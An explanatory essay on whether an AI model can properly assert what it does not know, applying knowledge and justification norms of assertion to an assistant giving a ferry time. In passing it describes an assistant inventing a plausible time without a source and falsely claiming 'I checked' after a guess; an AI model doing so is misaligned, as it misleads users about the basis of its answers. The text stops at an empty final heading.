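# Whether an AI system can be justified in claiming knowledge it lacks

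## Claiming, knowing, having grounds and understanding

AI assistants often state as fact things they do not know. Whether they can be justified in doing so is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and the reasons people have for their beliefs, and for the philosophy of language, which includes the study of what people do when they make a claim. Since the 1990s, philosophers in both fields have argued over the norm of assertion, the rule for when a speaker may properly assert something. Some hold that people should assert only what they know, while others hold that good enough grounds are sufficient. Most of these philosophers had human speakers in mind, so applying their arguments to machines first requires defining the everyday words "claim", "know", "justified" and "understand".

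### Five answers about a ferry

Suppose a traveller on an island asks an assistant when the last ferry leaves tonight, and it answers, "The last ferry leaves at 22:40." That answer could come about in at least five ways.

1. *The current timetable.* The assistant reads the ferry company's current timetable, finds 22:40 there and is right.
2. *The changed timetable.* The assistant reads the official timetable and finds 22:40, but the company moved the sailing to 22:10 a few minutes ago. The answer is wrong.
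3. *The lucky guess.* The assistant has seen no timetable. It names 22:40 anyway, and the ferry happens to leave at 22:40.
4. *The wrong guess.* The assistant has again seen no timetable and names 22:40, but the ferry leaves at 22:10.
5. *The unexplained timetable.* The assistant reads the current timetable and is right, but it cannot say why the Sunday ferry leaves at a different time or what a public holiday would change.

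The traveller gets the same sentence every time and cannot tell from the wording how the assistant arrived at it. The assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to calculate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It builds an answer by repeating that calculation, adding one piece each time. A timetable in the text given to the model can influence the calculation, but without one the model can still use patterns learned in training to produce a time of day that fits the sentence.

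### Assertion, truth and grounds

Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, describe asserting as claiming that something is the case. The same words can also be used without making that claim. The logician Gottlob Frege stressed the difference between putting a thought forward as true and merely entertaining it. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not asserted that it is raining. Similarly, an assistant that says "If the last ferry leaves at 22:40, you have time for dinner", or reads that sentence aloud from a novel, has not told the traveller when the ferry leaves.

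Guesses are harder to separate from assertions, because a guess also presents something as true in a weak sense. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) holds that a speaker asserts something by explicitly presenting it as true and thereby committing to its truth. If the claim turns out false, the hearer may hold the speaker to account. If the hearer asks "How do you know?", the speaker has to offer some support or withdraw the claim. To assert something is therefore to present it as true so that a hearer may rely on it, as the traveller does when ordering dessert at ten past ten. Some philosophers deny that an AI system can make such a commitment. If they are right, the assistant's answers only look like assertions.

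Whether the answer is true depends on the ferry, not on the assistant. A claim can be true even if nobody has any way to tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a coin that somebody flips and never checks, which may have landed heads. The lucky guess is therefore as true as the answer from the current timetable.

They differ in their grounds, meaning the evidence or reliable process that supports a claim when the speaker makes it. Epistemologists disagree about whether evidence or process is basic. Evidentialists such as Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that a belief is justified when it is the attitude that best fits the person's evidence. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when beliefs formed the same way are mostly true. An official ferry timetable provides grounds on either account, because it is good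 evidence and people who rely on it are usually right.

All of this holds for the changed timetable too. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and few philosophers would disagree. The assistant's answer in that case is a supported claim because the information available to it was sufficient, even though the ferry had already moved to 22:10. The two guesses have no such support, and finding a timetable afterwards would not supply it. "Hallucination", the common name for a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence, covers the wrong guess but not the lucky one, although the assistant had equally little evidence for both.

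Having grounds available is also different from using them. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then decides it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. She has good reason for her belief but does not hold it for that reason. An assistant that had the timetable open and took 22:40 from somewhere else would be in much the same position.

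### Knowledge and luck

Knowledge requires truth, so in the changed timetable case the assistant does not know that the ferry leaves at 22:40, however good its grounds. Knowledge also requires more than luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* collects statements of this point from several epistemologists, including Marshall Swain's remark that "lucky guesses do not constitute factual knowledge." Everyday talk is sometimes looser. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just count the ones who answer "Vienna", and in that thin sense the assistant with the lucky guess "knows" when the ferry leaves. Most philosophers who accept the thin sense agree that there is also a stronger one, and the arguments about assertion concern the stronger one.

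Gettier's three-page paper gives two counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as true belief with good grounds. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, but he does not know it, because his evidence was all about Jones and the belief is made true by the contents of his own pocket. Many philosophers have since tried to repair the definition with a fourth condition, for instance that the belief must not rest on a false step, but others have found new counterexamples and no definition has won wide acceptance.

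None of the five ferry answers is a Gettier case. The lucky guess comes closest, but unlike Smith's belief, it has no grounds. The assistant would be in Smith's position if it read last winter's timetable, which the company had left on its website by mistake, and the summer ferry happened to leave at the same time. The traditional definition of knowledge also requires belief, and whether a language model believes anything is a separate dispute. Most of the comparison between the ferry cases doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because the cases differ in whether the answer is true and what grounds the assistant has for it.

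### Understanding

In the unexplained timetable case, the assistant has as good a claim to know the departure time as it has with the current timetable, but it doesn't grasp how the service works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts knowledge with understanding using a similar example: someone can pass on the knowledge that the next train arrives at 4:15 just by saying so, but a teacher who explains Type II diabetes has no guarantee that the students will understand it as the teacher does. Understanding involves connections that a single piece of knowledge can lack, such as what caused something and what would have been different if the cause had been different.

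Several philosophers, including Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt, tie understanding to what a person can do with it. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Alison Hills adds that accepting an explanation on someone's word is not enough, since a person can do that with only a dim sense of how the reason connects to what it explains. An assistant could repeat from the company's website that the Sunday ferry leaves earlier because fewer people commute, yet be unable to work out whether a holiday Monday would follow the same pattern, so asking it about the Monday is a better test of understanding than asking it to explain the Sunday schedule.

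Some philosophers doubt that understanding is so special. Kareem Khalifa argues that it involves the same abilities scientists use when they test explanations and rule out bad ones. Stephen Grimm points out that some understanding passes easily from one person to another. If you are late and say "traffic", I now understand why. So understanding comes in degrees, and the assistant that can say nothing about Sundays or holidays has very little of it. People are poor judges of how much they have. The psychologist Frank Keil found that they often think they understand how a helicopter takes off or how pedals drive a bicycle, and are badly wrong. Here, understanding means grasping how or why something is so, and a speaker shows it by explaining the matter and answering new questions about it. A few writers on assertion have asked whether some assertions are improper without understanding, even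 when the speaker knows them to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* mentions Carter and Gordon's proposal that different assertions may need different kinds of standing.

### Two ways of claiming knowledge

An assistant can claim knowledge it lacks just by stating something it does not know. The sentence "The last ferry leaves at 22:40" does not mention knowledge, but some philosophers, beginning with G. E. Moore, have held that people who flatly assert something represent themselves as knowing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives evidence from conversation. It sounds absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", although both halves could be true together. A speaker who is asked "How do you know?" cannot avoid the question by replying that he never claimed to know. And a speaker who falls back on "I think so"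 or "probably" seems to have replaced the original claim with a weaker one. If Moore was right, the assistant claims knowledge it lacks in both guesses and in the changed timetable case.

The other way is to say so outright, with "I know it leaves at 22:40" or "I checked the timetable". Austin (1946), in *Other Minds*, compared "I know" with "I promise". On his account, if I say I am sure, you can accept it or not, and if you rely on me, that is partly your responsibility. If I say I know, "I give others my word", and you may then say that you know too, on my authority. A traveller who hears "I know" from the assistant and passes it on to a friend is relying on the assistant's authority in this way.

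Austin also thought that people are often right to say "I know" in cases where they later turn out to have been mistaken. On this view, a concrete reason to suspect a mistake in the case at hand rules out saying "I know", but the general fact that people make mistakes does not. Later philosophers have harshly criticized the comparison with promising, and one called it "valueless". Vaccarino Bremner (2020), in *'When you (say you) know, you can't be wrong'*, defends Austin by separating two questions that the critics tended to merge, whether a person knew and whether the person was justified in saying "I know". In the changed timetable case, the assistant did not know, but with no sign that anything had changed, it might still have been warranted in saying that it did.

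"I checked", by contrast, reports something the assistant did, so it is true or false regardless of when the ferry sails. In the changed timetable case, "I checked the timetable" is true, although the departure time is wrong. If the assistant said the same thing after a lucky guess, the traveller would catch the ferry by relying on a false statement about where the answer came from.

### Three meanings of "justified"

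Calling the assistant justified may mean that it had good grounds for what it said, that it was entitled to say it, or that it has a good excuse for saying it. People easily shift between these meanings, partly because they often apply together.

Having grounds for a claim is different from being permitted to make it. A clerk at the ferry company who has agreed to keep next month's timetable secret may have excellent grounds for a claim about it and still not be permitted to make it. Someone who lies to save a life has no grounds for the lie, yet most people would say that telling it was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion treats these as judgements about what is permissible all things considered, including morality, manners and the law. Philosophers who argue about the norm of assertion mean a narrower kind of permission. They ask what standing a speaker must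 have towards a claim for the assertion to be proper as an assertion, regardless of any other reasons for or against making it.

The distinction between permission and excuse comes from Austin's *A Plea for Excuses*. Someone who justifies an action accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but does not accept full responsibility. In Austin's example of a dropped tea-tray, "an emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification and "there was a wasp" is an excuse. An excuse need not involve any grounds. A clerk who blurts out a departure time because someone is threatening him has an excuse for saying it, even if he has no idea whether it is right.

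These meanings are hardest to keep apart in the case of the changed timetable. The assistant had good grounds, on any ordinary view of evidence, but what it said was false. If speakers may assert only what they know, the assistant broke the rule but is blameless, because it has a very good excuse. It broke no rule if good grounds are enough.

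## The view that only what is known may be asserted

The best-known version of the knowledge norm comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson (1996), who held that one must assert something only if one knows it. He compared this to a rule of a game. A chess player who moves a bishop sideways has broken a rule but is still playing chess. Similarly, a speaker who asserts something without knowing it has still asserted it, which is why others can criticise the speaker for doing so. The criticism need not be moral. Williamson likened the speaker to someone who gives an order without the authority to give it. The rule never obliges anyone to speak, so people who stay silent cannot break it.

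When you conjecture, assert or swear to something, you are trying to get it right, but each act requires a different amount of evidence. You may conjecture something that is only a little more likely than not, but you should swear to something only if you have unusually good evidence. Assertion falls somewhere between the two. Most of the argument for making knowledge its standard is based on how people talk.

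### The lottery ticket

Suppose you hold one of 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery with a single winner. The organisers have drawn the winner but not announced it. A friend who knows only how many tickets there were tells you flatly, "Your ticket lost." On the friend's evidence, the chance of this is 999 in 1,000, and suppose it is true. Williamson and many other philosophers judge that the friend still should not have said it, and that you could fairly resent it once you learned that the friend had relied only on the odds. It would have been fine to say, "Your ticket almost certainly lost." The flat statement still seems wrong even with a million tickets.

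The simplest explanation is that your friend did not know that the ticket had lost. Williamson rejected another explanation, that your friend took too great a risk of saying something false. People do need better evidence when a mistake would be worse. For example, nobody should bury a person without good evidence that the person is dead. But suppose the organisers will announce the result in five minutes and you hardly care about it. Your friend then ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of giving you a false belief about a trivial matter for five minutes, and people rarely criticise each other for risks that small.

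*Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (DeRose 1996) also supports this view, by comparing a newspaper report with a lottery ticket. Your morning newspaper lists last night's basketball score as Knicks 83, Bulls 95. Newspapers occasionally print scores the wrong way round, and this is more likely than your having won a lottery with 20 million tickets. Yet you can flatly assert that the Bulls won but not that your ticket lost, even though the first claim is less likely to be true. DeRose explains the difference by what you would believe if you were wrong. If your ticket had won, you would still believe, until the announcement, that it had lost. If the Bulls had lost, you would probably have read that in the newspaper. People therefore credit you with knowing that the Bulls won but not that your ticket lost.

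Williamson also argued that the point holds for almost any claim, not just claims about lotteries. Suppose you have no idea whether the ferry runs on Christmas Day. A clerk who knows holds a lottery with 1,000 tickets and gives each player a slip of paper. The winner's slip has the right answer about the ferry, and the other 999 slips have the wrong one. Yours reads "No ferry on Christmas Day." The chance that your ticket lost is 0.999, so the chance that the ferry runs is also 0.999. If that entitled you to assert that the ferry runs, you could also assert that your ticket lost, because you know that the ferry runs if and only if your ticket lost. But you are not entitled to assert that your ticket lost, so you are not entitled to assert that the ferry runs either. On this argument, no probability short of 1 is enough by itself to entitle you to assert something.

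The main rival explanation is that your friend's statement was misleading. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, hearers assume that speakers are telling them more than they can already work out. You know how many tickets there were, so when your friend says flatly that yours lost, you assume that the friend has inside information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Matthew Weiner uses Grice's ideas to defend a rule that requires only truth. Williamson replied that "Your ticket almost certainly lost" should then be misleading as well, since you could have worked that out too. If this explanation were right, the flat statement would also become acceptable if you had no idea how many tickets there were, or if your friend added "but I don't mean that I have inside information," but it remains unacceptable in both cases.

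These replies are good, but they depend on the judgement that the flat statement is improper. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, points out that even some defenders of the norm do not share this judgement, and he calls the lottery evidence "less probative" for that reason.

### "It is raining, but I don't know that it is"

Far more people think "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong. Like Moore's sentence about barking dogs, it could well be true, and it sounds fine after an "if", as in "If it is raining and I don't know it, I'll get wet." Williamson used the knowledge norm to derive what is wrong with asserting it. Here *p* stands for "it is raining" and *Kp* for "I know that it is raining".

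1. I may assert "*p* and not-*Kp*" only if I know all of it.
2. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them, so I know the first half. That gives *Kp*.
3. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the second half is true. That gives not-*Kp*.
4. *Kp* and not-*Kp* contradict each other. I can therefore never know the whole sentence, and can never properly assert it.

A rule that required only good grounds would not have this result. In the lottery case, your friend has excellent evidence that your ticket lost but is aware of not knowing that it did. Under such a rule, your friend could properly say, "Your ticket lost, but I don't know that it did."

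The argument may also support a stricter norm, on which only what is certain may be asserted, because "It is raining, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds bad too. Vollet defends a norm of certainty in *Certainty and Assertion*. Williamson thought that people are just reluctant to separate knowledge from certainty in ordinary talk. When they do separate them, he argued, assertion requires knowledge rather than certainty, since someone can properly say that it is raining while admitting that Descartes would not have called this certain. That example has less force against Vollet, who holds that what counts as certain depends on the context.

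A milder rule, which would let people assert whatever they rationally believe they know, is harder to dismiss. It also rules out the odd sentence, because anyone who follows the four steps can see that it is impossible to know it. It rules out the lottery statement too, since your friend has no reason to think that the arithmetic amounts to knowledge. Williamson rejected the milder rule because of what it implies about honest mistakes. Suppose it is winter, and a film crew has covered the street outside your window with white foam. You look out and say, "There is snow outside." You rationally believe you know this, so under the milder rule you have said nothing improper. Williamson held that something is wrong with the statement itself, not just with your belief. He added that the milder rule makes the authority to assert something too easy to get, because anyone could give you the right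 to assert a falsehood by tricking you convincingly enough.

This argument is weaker than the four steps. People can agree that it is bad to have said something false without agreeing that the speaker broke a rule. The odd sentence is good evidence that assertion is tied to knowledge in some way, but it does not settle whether speakers must know what they assert or only need good reason to think they know it.

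### "How do you know?"

A hearer can ask "How do you know?" after almost any assertion, but "Where did you read that?" is out of place unless there is reason to think the speaker read it somewhere. Turri (2016), in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, recalls driving his wife to the hospital to give birth and telling her they would be there in ten minutes. Their two-year-old daughter asked from the back, "Daddy, how you know that?" and he had no answer.

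Turri notes that listeners can challenge an assertion with increasing force. They can politely assume that the speaker knows ("How do you know?"), openly question it ("Do you really know that?"), or reject it ("You don't know that!"). A knowledge requirement on assertion would explain why each challenge is more aggressive than the last. People also talk about knowledge before anyone has asserted anything. They answer "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" the same way, and someone who can't help replies "I don't know" even when asked only about the meeting.

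Someone who thinks that good grounds are enough could say that "How do you know?" is just the usual way of asking for reasons. "What makes you think so?" is also a fair question, and good reasons usually satisfy whoever asks either one. Williamson replies that a speaker should then be able to answer "Do you know that?" with "No" and let the claim stand. Benton imagines a person who says that it is raining, concedes when challenged that he does not know, and then insists, "Still, it's raining." This is the odd sentence again, spread over a conversation, and Benton argues that both call for the same explanation.

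The reply works well against speakers who admit that they do not know. But a speaker with good evidence that is misleading would answer the challenge by giving that evidence, and nobody would notice a problem until the facts came out. The milder rule could explain the challenge about as well.

Benton relies most on how many patterns the knowledge norm explains. For example, it is odd to say "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know this", because someone who knows has no need to hedge. He also takes up an argument from the philosopher Jonathan Adler. A detective says that either Miss Scarlett was the murderer or the weapon was a wrench. A colleague replies that the wrench was too heavy for Miss Scarlett, so both cannot be true. If the detective's claim were only probable, this reply would make it less probable. If, say, there had been a 0.9 chance that at least one part was true and a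 0.5 chance that both were, the reply would lower the 0.9 to 0.8. Yet neither speaker treats the reply as an objection. They combine the two claims and conclude that exactly one part is true, as people do when they reason from things they think they know.

### Breaking the rule with an excuse

The most common objection to the knowledge norm is that people who say something false on good evidence seem to have done nothing improper. Williamson answered that their assertion was reasonable but not permitted. If it is reasonable for you to believe that you know there is snow outside, it is reasonable for you to say that there is snow outside, and this excuses you for breaking the rule if there is none.

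DeRose later drew the same distinction, calling the two kinds primary and secondary propriety. An assertion is proper in the primary sense if the speaker actually meets the standard, which here means knowing, and in the secondary sense if the speaker reasonably thinks she meets it. Your remark about the snow is proper only in the secondary sense. If a student knows the answer but is convinced that she is guessing, stating it flatly may be proper only in the primary sense.

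A speaker may also break the rule knowingly and for a good reason. If you have seconds to catch a train, I might shout "That's your train!" because it probably is. I would still be breaking the rule, but the need to help you outweighs it. Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion*, observes that all sides accept such exceptions.

Critics, including Jennifer Lackey and Mikkel Gerken, have attacked the appeal to excuses. One complaint is that it seems able to defend any rule against any counterexample. Suppose someone proposed that people may assert only what every expert agrees on. You might object that a doctor did nothing wrong in telling a patient something that one obscure expert disputes. The rule's defender could reply that the doctor reasonably thought all the experts agreed, and so had an excuse.

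Benton answers that every rule with a condition gives rise to this distinction, since people can always be reasonably mistaken about whether they meet the condition. He also cites experiments in which many people denied that a blameless person had broken any rule, even when the person plainly had. The excuse covers only speakers who reasonably think they are complying. The rule about experts fails because people often assert things they know some expert disputes, and nobody minds.

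The knowledge norm must pass the same test with speakers who realise they do not know. The lottery statement supports the norm, at least for those who find the statement improper. Predictions are harder to reconcile with it, because Weiner argues that people properly make predictions they do not know to be true. But Williamson thought that someone who flatly asserts "I won't be knocked down by a bus tomorrow" invites the reply "You don't know that." The complaint about excuses therefore does not refute the norm, but it does mean honest mistakes are poor evidence for either side.

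Schechter (2017), in *No Need for Excuses*, describes a passer-by who asks Smith for the fastest way to Thayer Street. Smith knows the area well and recommends Benefit Street, which is the right answer on Monday. On Tuesday, a burst water main has closed Benefit Street, but Smith doesn't know. By Wednesday the street is open again. Schechter holds that Smith ought to give the same answer on all three days, and that keeping quiet would be equally bad on each. He argues that an excuse can explain why nobody should blame Smith for Tuesday's answer, but not why Smith ought to have given it.

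Williamson later added two further norms that might help. If there is a rule, people should also be the sort of person who follows it, and in any situation they should do what such a person would do. Smith meets both norms on Tuesday. But Williamson accepts that these derived norms usually have less force than the original. It is worse to break a promise than to fail to do what a promise-keeper would have done. Schechter replies that Smith's obligation is no weaker on Tuesday than on Monday. A defender could say that Smith has to answer because people should be helpful, and that the knowledge norm only restricts which answers are proper. Schechter sees a risk that the duty to be helpful could then explain the rest of the evidence too, making the knowledge norm unnecessary.

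### Doing without a norm of assertion

Schechter concludes that assertion probably has no norm of its own, and that people should say whatever is most helpful in the circumstances. That may be something false, as when a physics tutor leaves out qualifications that would only confuse a beginner. Herman Cappelen goes further and doubts that assertion is a useful category at all. Benton replies that merely suggesting that general norms might account for the evidence does not explain it.

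Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, does offer an explanation, which is that assertion is a kind of action, and people should not act on beliefs that are poorly supported or otherwise faulty. When the British prime minister Theresa May called an early election in 2017 and lost her majority, critics could fault her aim or her acting on too little evidence that she would win more seats. Likewise, if you tell a tourist that the station is round the corner, you are acting on your belief that it is. If people should act only on what they know, this general norm covers the lottery statement, the odd sentence and the challenge.

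Others had tried to derive the knowledge norm from more basic ones. Frank Hindriks and Kent Bach each reasoned that people must believe only what they know and must assert only what they believe, so they must assert only what they know. Brian Ball objected that "must" changes meaning from a requirement of good thinking to a requirement of honesty. Greenberg avoids the problem by using a single norm throughout.

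The proposal also gives a more natural account of lies. Someone hiding Jews under the floorboards who tells the Nazis at the door that nobody is there asserts something without knowing it to be true. Under Williamson's rule, this counts against the statement, even if saving lives matters far more. Greenberg finds it very strange to complain that the speaker didn't know that nobody was there, and most readers will probably agree.

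Greenberg deliberately leaves open whether a belief has to be known, true or justified before someone acts on it. The dispute about whether people may claim things they do not know therefore continues as a dispute about which beliefs they may act on. The change could still matter for AI systems, because Williamson's rule applies to anything that makes assertions, whereas Greenberg's applies only to speakers who act on beliefs, and it is disputed whether language models have beliefs.

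### The ferry answers under the knowledge norm

If an assistant can know and assert things at all, the knowledge norm gives these results for the five ferry answers:

| Answer | Does the assistant know? | Did it keep the rule? | Is there an excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current timetable | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Changed timetable | No, because the answer is false | No | Yes |
| Lucky guess | No, because it is right by luck | No | No |
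| Wrong guess | No | No | No |
| Unexplained timetable | Yes | Yes | None needed |

Under this norm, a lucky guess about when a ferry leaves is as improper as a wrong one, even though it gets the traveller there on time. Giving the departure time from a timetable the assistant can't explain is entirely proper, since the norm doesn't require understanding. An assistant that relied on last winter's timetable and was right only by luck would have broken the norm, but it would have an excuse.

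On this view, an AI system is never justified in asserting what it does not know, if "justified" means entitled to assert it. Good grounds can only excuse the assertion. In the case of the changed timetable, the system could have followed the rule by saying "The official timetable gives 22:40", which it knew.

It is unclear whether it makes sense to blame or excuse a program, but people can blame its maker. Williamson's idea that one should be the sort of speaker who follows the rule suggests how to judge the maker. A company that has taken care to build an assistant that answers from current timetables, and otherwise says that it does not know, has a good excuse if an answer is wrong because a ferry company changed a sailing at the last minute. A company that knows its assistant makes up a plausible time whenever it has no timetable has no such excuse, even when the guess is right.

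## The view that good grounds are enough

The justification norm says that a speaker should assert something only if they have good enough grounds for it, whether or not it is true. If that is right, a speaker can be fully entitled to claim something without knowing it. On this view, the assistant that relied on the changed timetable needs no excuse, whereas under the knowledge norm it broke a rule but had an excellent excuse.

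### Good bets that lose

McKinnon (2012), in *Reasonable Assertions*, defends this view by comparing assertion with betting. Suppose Alan and Bonnie have each staked $1,000 on a hand of poker, with one card still to come. Bonnie has a 95 per cent chance of winning the $2,000 pot. Her expected winnings are 0.95 × $2,000 = $1,900, so her bet has an expected profit of $900, and Alan's has an expected loss of $900. The last card happens to favour Alan, and he wins. A good poker player would still say that Bonnie bet well and Alan bet badly. Players want to win, but they judge a bet by its expected value because they can't control which card comes next.

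McKinnon thinks defenders of the knowledge norm have mistaken the goal of assertion for its rule. Speakers hope to say something true, and perhaps to pass on knowledge, as gamblers hope to win. But a speaker who fails has not necessarily done anything improper.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa draws the opposite lesson from archery. An archer shoots to hit the target, so a shot that misses is defective, however skilful the archer. McKinnon replies that an action can turn out badly without anyone having done it badly. That seems right about archery, but it does not settle whether the norm of assertion concerns how an assertion turns out or how well it was made. The analogy explains how a false assertion could be proper, but we need other evidence that some are.

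### Four versions of the rule

Philosophers who accept the justification norm state it in different ways:

- Igor Douven: you should assert something only if it is rationally credible to you.
- Jennifer Lackey: you should assert something only if it is reasonable for you to believe it, and that must be at least part of why you assert it.
- Rachel McKinnon: you may assert something only if you have supportive reasons for it and the relevant conventional and practical features of the situation are present.
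- Mikkel Gerken: you may assert something only if your warrant for believing it is strong enough for the conversation you are in.

Lackey's rule differs from Douven's mainly in its second half, which concerns why the speaker makes the claim. McKinnon's rule is more permissive than either. In one of McKinnon's examples, Jim, a science teacher, tells his sixth-grade class that electrons orbit the nucleus much as planets orbit the sun. Jim knows that physicists have abandoned this model, so it is not reasonable for him to believe it, and both Douven's rule and Lackey's forbid him to assert it. McKinnon thinks he asserts it properly, because it is reasonable for the pupils to believe their teacher and the simple model prepares them for the accurate one.

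Gerken (2012) holds that the required strength of warrant varies with the context. He adds that in one central type of conversation, speakers need "discursive justification", meaning they must be able to give their reasons. A clairvoyant with reliable hunches but no idea where they came from would not have it, so a reliable process is not enough in such conversations.

Simion, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility*, reports two more arguments for Douven's kind of rule, that it is simpler than the knowledge norm and that it explains how people talk just as well. The second is hard to defend for sentences like "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." Lackey admits that her rule alone would sometimes permit such sentences, as well as the outright claim that a lottery ticket lost. She therefore adds that speakers should not assert something they can reasonably expect to be misleading,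 given the purpose of the conversation.

Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, finds this addition too demanding. In one example, a woman studied philosophy in a society where men assume that educated women went to secretarial school. She can predict that they will misunderstand her when she mentions her education, but she doesn't have to correct them every time. Willard-Kyle also asks why the sentence about the rain would mislead anyone, unless hearers already expect speakers to be in a position to know what they assert.

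Douven proposes a neater solution, on which you rationally believe something only if you are at least as confident that you know it as that you don't. Nobody can know the whole sentence about the rain, so a rational person has confidence 0 that they know it and confidence 1 that they don't, and therefore can't rationally believe it. Willard-Kyle objects that people who grew up among philosophical sceptics might be convinced that they know nothing and still rationally believe that it is raining. Douven's test also makes rational belief depend on beliefs about knowledge, in a theory that was supposed to do without knowledge.

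### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Lackey's best-known argument against the knowledge norm concerns a speaker who has excellent grounds for a claim she doesn't believe. Ferreira Filho (2025), in *From objections to KNA to a case for a hearer-centered norm*, quotes the case in full. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher and devout Christian, has believed in creationism since early childhood. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that her belief rests on faith. But she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so after consulting reliable library books, she tells her class, "Modern-day Homo sapiens evolved from Homo erectus," and the children believe her.

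Stella doesn't believe what she said, so on the usual view of knowledge she doesn't know it. Yet she seems to have spoken as a teacher should. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion and concludes that an unreliable believer can still be a reliable source of testimony.

Sosa replies that Stella speaks for an institution. A newsreader can properly read out a bulletin without believing it because the news organisation stands behind the information, just as Stella's school stands behind what she teaches. McKinnon objects that this would require separate norms for doctors, teachers, plumbers and ice cream vendors.

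Willard-Kyle tests this reply by taking the institution out of an example. In another of Lackey's cases, Sebastian, a paediatrician, no longer believes that vaccines are unconnected with autism, because his daughter's diagnosis came soon after a vaccination. He recognises that the evidence has not changed and that his doubt probably comes from grief, so he tells a patient's parents that there is no connection. Now suppose that Sebastian says the same thing to two strangers in the street, and then that he isn't a doctor but has studied the evidence carefully. His statement still seems proper. Sosa could say that Sebastian has taken on the role of public informant, but in that sense everyone who asserts something has a role.

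Kvanvig suspects that people approve of these assertions because of the good they do. Willard-Kyle answers with the example of a boy, Jimmy, who has good evidence that Santa Claus does not exist but can't quite stop believing, perhaps for fear of getting no presents. Jimmy tells his younger brother, "There is no Santa." He may have been unkind, but there is nothing wrong with what he said as an assertion.

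One could also reply that Stella does know. Ferreira Filho describes experiments in which Turri asked people about speakers like her, and most agreed that "at some level" such a speaker believed or knew what she said. But knowing "at some level" is close to the thin sense of "know" in which even the assistant's lucky guess about the ferry counts as knowledge. A defender of the knowledge norm who relied on it would have to accept that the lucky guess meets the norm too. A few philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief, which would save the norm more directly, but most disagree.

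Stella's case is therefore good evidence that proper assertion does not require belief, but much weaker evidence that grounds are enough, because what she told the class was true. Willard-Kyle's own rule is that one should assert only what one is in a position to know, which is roughly knowledge without the belief. Stella's evidence may not put her in that position, given everything else she believes, but Sebastian's evidence does put him there, so the rule permits his statement. It forbids the answer from the changed timetable because nobody can be in a position to know a falsehood.

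### A system that may have no beliefs

If Stella and Sebastian assert properly, an AI system does not have to believe a claim to assert it properly. This removes one obstacle for language models, since it is disputed whether they have beliefs. But Lackey's rule still requires that the claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe, and it is unclear what this means for a speaker that may be unable to believe anything.

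Willard-Kyle gives the example of a hypochondriac who cannot accept that he does not have the flu, even though several tests have come back negative and his doctor has told him he doesn't have it. He is in a position to know this, because another person with the same evidence would know it. Lackey has agreed that her rule can be read similarly, as requiring that a speaker be in a position to believe the claim reasonably. On this reading, the assistant with the official timetable satisfies the rule, since anyone looking at that timetable could reasonably believe that the ferry leaves at 22:40. But the hypochondriac has plenty of other beliefs, and these examples do not show that the idea can legitimately be extended to something that may have none.

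The second half of Lackey's rule is harder to check. Suppose someone asks you where Tom is, and you pick a place at random and say he's at the bar. He is there, and he had told you he would be, but you didn't stop to remember that. Like Ingrid with her black cat, you had grounds for your answer but didn't use them. An assistant with the timetable open could also answer without using it.

Developers could test for this by changing the timetable in the text they give the model. If they replace 22:40 with 22:10 and the answer changes to match, the timetable was at least part of the reason for the answer. If the model still answers 22:40, the time came from somewhere else.

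Passing this test may not be enough. A photocopy also changes with the original, but a photocopier copies a page whether or not it is credible. Stella chose her books because they were reliable. An assistant that would copy a departure time from a joke website as readily as from the official timetable is more like the photocopier. An assistant that prefers the official timetable, and stops relying on it when it finds a cancellation notice, comes closer to asserting something because it is reasonable to believe.

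Training complicates the matter because developers often train assistants on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer a confident answer to "I don't know." McKinnon describes a second creationist teacher, Norbert, who thinks scientists are deluded and teaches evolution only to keep his job. He says the same sentence as Stella, but McKinnon judges his assertion improper because he is not trying to help anyone learn the truth. An assistant that names a departure time only because such answers earned high ratings resembles Norbert, although his lesson at least comes from a sound curriculum.

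*AI assertion* also considers models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, for "groundedness", roughly the tendency to give answers that sources support. Such training makes the support for an answer part of why the model gives it. Lackey's rule requires only that the grounds be part of the reason, so an answer that depends on a timetable could meet it even if ratings also shaped the assistant's habits. The rule would still exclude an answer from a model that had no timetable or other relevant information.

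Willard-Kyle would leave this requirement out of the norm. People can do the right thing for the wrong reason, and the person who guessed that Tom was at the bar can be criticised for ignoring the norm even though they didn't break it. Leaving the requirement out would make it easier for a model to comply with the norm, but hearers would have less assurance about how the model arrived at its answers.

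### The best assertion and a permissible one

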